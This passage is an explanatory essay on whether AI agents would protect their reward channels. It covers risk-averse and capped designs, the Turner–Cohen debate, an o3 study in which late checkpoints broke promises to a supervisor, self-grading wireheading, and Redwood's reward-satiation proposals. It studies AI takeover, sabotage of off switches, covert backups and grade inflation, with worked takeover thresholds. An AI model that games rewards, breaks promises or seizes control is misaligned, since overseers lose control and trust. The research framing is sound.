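and a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $40 has a utility of 0.330. The even chance of $100 has an expected utility of only 0.316. Utility can never exceed 1, however large the prize, so this AI would take a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. It also doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer.

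We can apply the same function to an agent's discounted future reward. The agent still prefers a safer channel, because a lower hazard makes a long run of rewards more likely and a longer run always has higher utility. But it needs better odds than an ordinary reward maximizer before it gambles on a takeover. Suppose α = 0.05 per unit of discounted reward, and an attempted takeover would lead either to endless reward or to none. With a hazard of 0.01, the agent needs about an 81 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary reward maximizer. With a hazard of 0.001, it needs 98 per cent, compared with 91 per cent.

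Risk aversion can make the agent more willing to give up reward for protection that is sure to work. This agent would go without reward for about 95 steps to build the locked enclosure from the earlier example, compared with 59 for an ordinary maximizer. It accepts the longer wait because the work is safe, the result is certain, and it most wants to avoid an early cut that leaves it with very little reward.

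*Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that its proposal would not restrain an AI nearly certain to win. An AI could also be so risk-averse that it prefers a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of a $394 payment. For an agent whose reward is already at its maximum, the equivalent of that theft would be a small, almost undetectable act of sabotage against the off switch.

Like an ordinary maximizer, the risk-averse agent gambles more readily when its channel is under threat. If the hazard were 0.1, it would attempt a takeover with about a one in three chance of success, while an ordinary maximizer would attempt one with a 10 per cent chance.

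*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a related design for an agent that runs a car factory. The designers reward the number of cars and penalize uncertainty about that number. The penalty discourages investments that raise average output but make it very unpredictable. But people also create uncertainty, so the agent would have a reason to press them to become more predictable. An agent guarding a paper might likewise try to make engineers keep regular hours.

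The table compares the five designs when protection doesn't reduce the reward and the agent can lower its hazard but not to zero.

| Design | When it has enough protection | What it does about extreme measures |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a threshold of 90 | When the hazard is about 0.00112 or less | May take them, but need not if something milder reaches the threshold |
| Capped future utility | Never | Takes them if they raise its expected utility |
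| Fixed total of reward | When it is certain that it has the total | Takes them before then if they raise its chance of reaching the total |
| Quantilizer | Depends on the policy it draws | Takes them at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution |
| Risk-averse agent | Never | Takes them if they are safe enough |

### A cap that makes the incentive weaker

Even if a cap doesn't remove the agent's reason to protect its reward channel, it can weaken that reason. Holtman's factory agent might tamper with its own computer to register cars that don't exist and so raise its reward. To limit this gain, Holtman caps the reward for cars at twice the output the designers expect over the next few months. The designers then add a penalty for entering a safety zone around the computer, just large enough to cancel the most the agent could gain by tampering.

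Holtman warns that if designers leave the reward uncapped and make the penalty for a breach enormous, a capable agent would divert all its resources from making cars to protecting the computer from natural disasters and possible attackers. This could endanger people who never meant to go near the computer.

A lower cap would have a similar effect on a pinned reward. Suppose pushing the engineer away lowers the hazard on one step from 0.01 to 0.001, which is worth about 0.81 to an agent that will be careful afterwards. If the channel could deliver at most 0.1 per step instead of 1, and the agent still got nothing after a cut, the push would be worth only about 0.081. The agent would still prefer to push. But if the designers also subtracted 0.5 for touching the engineer, and the agent couldn't tamper with that penalty, the agent with the higher cap would push and the agent with the lower cap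 would not. Both would still tape down the paper if they could do it without touching anyone.

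## Reward-seeking in trained models and proposals to guarantee their reward

The argument that an agent will keep protecting its reward channel assumes that the agent maximizes future reward. Developers don't write that aim into a language model. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model to make the kinds of output that earned high reward more likely, and researchers disagree about what the model ends up pursuing as a result.

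### Does training by reward produce a reward seeker?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training a model with reward generally doesn't make it seek reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it. If a robot earns reward for watering plants, it has been processing information about plants and water when the reward arrives, so the training strengthens that processing. The robot need not have been thinking about reward at all. It may later work out that pressing its own reward button would bring more reward, but it would also see that this would train it to press buttons and neglect the plants. A robot that cares about plants would therefore leave the button alone.

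The hosts of Hear This Idea raised a similar objection with Cohen, comparing training to dog breeding. If a breeder keeps choosing the puppy that does best at some task, later generations will be good at the task, but no dog has to learn that anyone was choosing.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know what counts as success in the next game, so it must spend the first few minutes finding out what makes the score rise. An agent that does this well is treating the score as evidence about its goal, which Cohen considers the same as trying to maximize reward. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

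People seem to be a counterexample, since evolution selected them for leaving descendants and few of them try to leave as many as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a tendency only in real lives. Sperm banks, for instance, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations, including ones where old habits stop working, and discard a failing policy much sooner.

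Turner and Cohen are partly discussing different systems. Turner's argument is about what training usually produces, while Cohen's is about what a system would have to do to earn nearly the maximum reward in unfamiliar settings. Neither argument changes the mathematics of an optimal policy. Cohen's argument also does not determine the agent's horizon, because an agent can play each game very well without caring about anything that happens after the game ends.

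One part of Turner's case is weaker for language models. Pretraining exposes them to a lot of text about reward, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner has since accepted this, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that cares mainly about its reward signal.

### OpenAI's measurements

It is hard to tell whether trained models pursue reward, because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does what earns reward behave identically whenever what developers want is also what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes these models by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

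Researchers teach the model the grader's preferences by training it further on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. If the preferences were stated in the prompt, a capable model might suspect a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI responds, so the model has no behavior to imitate. In one version, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy of the model gets documents with the two preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is siding with the grader over the users.

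The two preferences need to conflict. When the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style may only have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints saved during a training run for o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. Preferences among the other three parties changed much less.

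They also tested honesty. The model needed a tool to finish a coding task, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
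|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any of the documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

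To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training and the original model's leaning toward the grader.

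They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. The gpt-oss-120b cheater shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, notes that this fits Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had absorbed the cheating less thoroughly.

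This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. However, the increase was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The o3 checkpoints had also not had the safety training that released models get, and o3 is no longer a recent model.

Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. But awareness of a grader is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than willingness to follow it.

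For the protection argument, the method's main limitation is that it doesn't show how long a model wants reward for. A model that wants a good mark on the present task would give the same results as one that wants reward for as long as it runs, but only the second has reason to guard its channel after the task is over. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Finally, following a grader's taste in code is a much less extreme behavior than seizing the grader.

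### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes an experiment in which models could set their own reward. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and the grade became its reward. In a second, it graded itself, but its reward depended on an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it gave no grade, and its reward again came from the outside measure.

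When Llama's self-grades set its reward on the summarizing task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 with the outside reward and no self-grading. On the same task, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was overconfidence that the models showed even without an incentive. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grades determined the reward. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can exploit the reward channel without abandoning the task.

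The study proves that a model maximizes its reward by giving itself the top grade for any discount factor, even zero, because this raises the next reward. But the proof assumes that the top grade is always available, so nobody can take the reward channel away and the model has no reason to protect it.

Turner's account could explain the result just as well. High grades brought high reward, so training made them more likely, which doesn't require the model to have wanted anything. Each update depended on how far the reward was above or below a running average of recent rewards. Once the model gives itself the same high grade every time, that difference is close to zero and training barely changes the model. This suggests that a constant high reward during this kind of training doesn't teach a model to guard its reward channel or to stop guarding it. The model would have to bring a protective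 habit from earlier training or learn one when its reward dropped.

No published experiment appears to give a trained model an assured maximum reward, some risk of losing it, and an action that would reduce the risk. Such an experiment would also need a comparison group with the same reward and no risk. If the model took the action equally often in both groups, it would probably be acting out of habit rather than trying to protect the reward. Researchers could create the two groups with invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, by teaching one copy of the model that people may withdraw its reward and the other that they can't.

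### Giving models what they want

If some models do want reward, developers could give it to them, as Alex Mallen proposes in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Developers would give a model nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

Mallen compares a desire for reward to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but a good person can have it, and most people would lie or steal only if they had no other way to eat. Similarly, a model that wants high scores might cheat at safety research to get them. If it were already sure of a high score, its other motives, which might include wanting to help, would influence its behavior more.

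How much developers must give up to guarantee a model's reward depends on the model's exact goal. If the goal is for developers to run a training update with a reward of 1, they give up little, because they can calculate the update and never use the updated model. If the goal is to influence the version of the model that they deploy, they have to give up more.

Mallen suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers take a typical task and fix a neutral outcome for a model that gets caught, such as the average reward from recent training. They also choose a satiation fraction, for example 0.99. Then they offer the model two options:

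- a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for doing the task well
- a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

They adjust the guaranteed payment until the model is roughly indifferent between the payment and the gamble, then repeat this with other tasks. Suppose the neutral outcome gives a reward of 0.5, the best outcome gives 1, and the model values reward in proportion to its size. The gamble and the payment, leaving out any bonus, are then both worth 0.995. A risk-averse model would accept a smaller payment.

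This leads to a simple condition for rebellion. Let the best cheap outcome be worth 1 to the model and the neutral outcome 0, so the payment is worth 0.99. Let c be the model's confidence that the developers will pay, and p its chance of successfully seizing control. If a broken promise and a failed rebellion both leave it with the neutral outcome, cooperating is worth 0.99c and rebelling is worth p. The model has a reason to rebel only if

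p > 0.99c

A model that is 95 per cent confident of receiving the promised reward would need about a 94 per cent chance of success before it rebelled, while one that is 50 per cent confident would need a chance just under one half. The developers' reputation for keeping promises therefore matters at least as much as the size of the reward.

### Long-run reward and reward for the current task

A long-run reward maximizer has to consider whether the developers will still be supplying reward a thousand steps from now, since they might go bankrupt, change their policy or replace the model. Suppose they supply a reward of 1 per step, and the chance that it permanently stops is 0.001 per step but would be 0.0001 if the model controlled the channel itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 90.99 under the developers' control and would be 99.02 under the model's.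 If a failed attempt to seize control leaves the model with 0, trying has the higher expected value when the chance of success is above 90.99/99.02, or about 0.92.

The guarantee still makes a difference. If the developers gave only 0.6 reward per step at the same hazard, that stream of reward would be worth about 54.6, and a 55 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt.

However, the required chance falls as the model becomes more patient. If h₁ is the hazard under the developers and h₂ the hazard under the model's own control, an attempt pays when

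p > (1 − γ + γh₂)/(1 − γ + γh₁)

With the same two hazards as before, this gives:

| Discount factor (γ) | Value under the developers | Value under its own control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 90.99 | 99.02 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 55% |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 5,000 | 18% |

As γ approaches 1, the required chance approaches 10 per cent, the ratio of the two hazards. The developers can't fix this by increasing the reward, because it is already at its maximum. They would have to deliver it more reliably. If they could reduce their own hazard to 0.0001, the model would gain nothing from taking over, however patient it was.

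Even then, the model could benefit from smaller, secret precautions. Suppose the hazard under the developers' guarantee is still 0.001 and γ is 0.99. The model could hide a backup of its reward channel, which would lower the hazard to 0.0009, but it would lose everything if the developers caught it at once. Success would raise the value from 90.99 to 91.82, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below about 0.9 per cent. A guarantee that the model loses only if it is caught therefore leaves it with an incentive to take precautions that are unlikely to be detected.

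The calculation changes if the model wants reward only for the current task, because seizing control then has to benefit it before the task ends. If the model is 99.9 per cent sure of getting its reward for this task, then under Mallen's condition it needs about a 98.9 per cent chance of success for seizing control to be worthwhile. Greater patience doesn't lower that threshold, and neither do doubts about future rewards, because the model doesn't value rewards after the current task.

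Mallen's experiments rely on this kind of separation between tasks. Developers can make the model different offers on different tasks because it seeks something new each time. If it sought permanent storage of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), they couldn't honestly test several offers, since they would ultimately either store the weights or not.

"Reward for this task" could still mean a stored number that the model would have an incentive to guard afterwards, like the memory cell in BoMAI's computer. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes to avoid this by training the model to seek a score that isn't stored anywhere. Its example is students who want good grades but would still take pride in good work if the teacher recorded the wrong mark.

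The spillway in the title is the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on the current task, by whatever standard they announce. If flawed rewards later encourage cheating, the training should strengthen this fairly harmless desire and not something worse. Once the model is in use, developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so no action would score better than another. The designers are counting on the model's other motives to make it choose well among those actions, and Redwood Research says it is uncertain whether good motives would survive the training.

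Guaranteeing a model the maximum score also wouldn't stop cheating that has become a habit. For example, a model might have learned to end a program early, so that the tests seem to pass, without thinking about its score.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports some early success in reducing cheating this way. But the approach failed without a preparatory "warm-start" stage, and the models cheated as much in testing as they had in training. These results concern cheating on tasks, and a model could stop cheating but still be motivated to guard the source of its score.

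### Where the guarantee fails

Mallen doesn't expect the proposal to work for every model. One difficulty is finding out what the model wants. Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer to a history question, or a 90 per cent chance of something cheap of its choice. The model reluctantly chose the donation in one conversation and chose neither in the other. Both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The denials could be accurate, but a model might also deny wanting reward because it expects its developers to disapprove.

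Even if developers find every easily satisfied desire, the model may have others that they can't satisfy. A model that seeks long-term power has no reason to give that up for a high score. Satisfying its easier desires could make matters worse, because its ambitions would then have more influence on its behavior. In Mallen's example, a model whose motives are 90 per cent easily satisfied and 10 per cent ambitious would act almost as though it were wholly ambitious. But it would have more reason to avoid getting caught than a wholly ambitious model, because it would lose what the developers were giving it.

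A satisfied model might also work less hard. In theory, an exact reward maximizer with 99 per cent of its reward guaranteed should work as hard for the last 1 per cent as it would for all of it, provided that effort doesn't reduce its reward. Mallen points out that if a real model works much less hard, this is some evidence that it doesn't pursue reward single-mindedly enough to seize power to get it. Developers could train the model to try harder, but it might then stop finding the guaranteed reward satisfying.

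The model may also doubt the promise. Developers control much of what a model learns, so it has reason to wonder whether they planted its memories of past rewards. It may become especially suspicious when developers will soon no longer need its cooperation. Mallen recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments and set up systems that make those promises more credible.

Mallen accepts that the method won't work indefinitely as models become more powerful. A model can overestimate its chance of seizing control and rebel too early. But if its chance really is above 99 per cent, it meets the condition for rebellion even when it trusts its developers completely.
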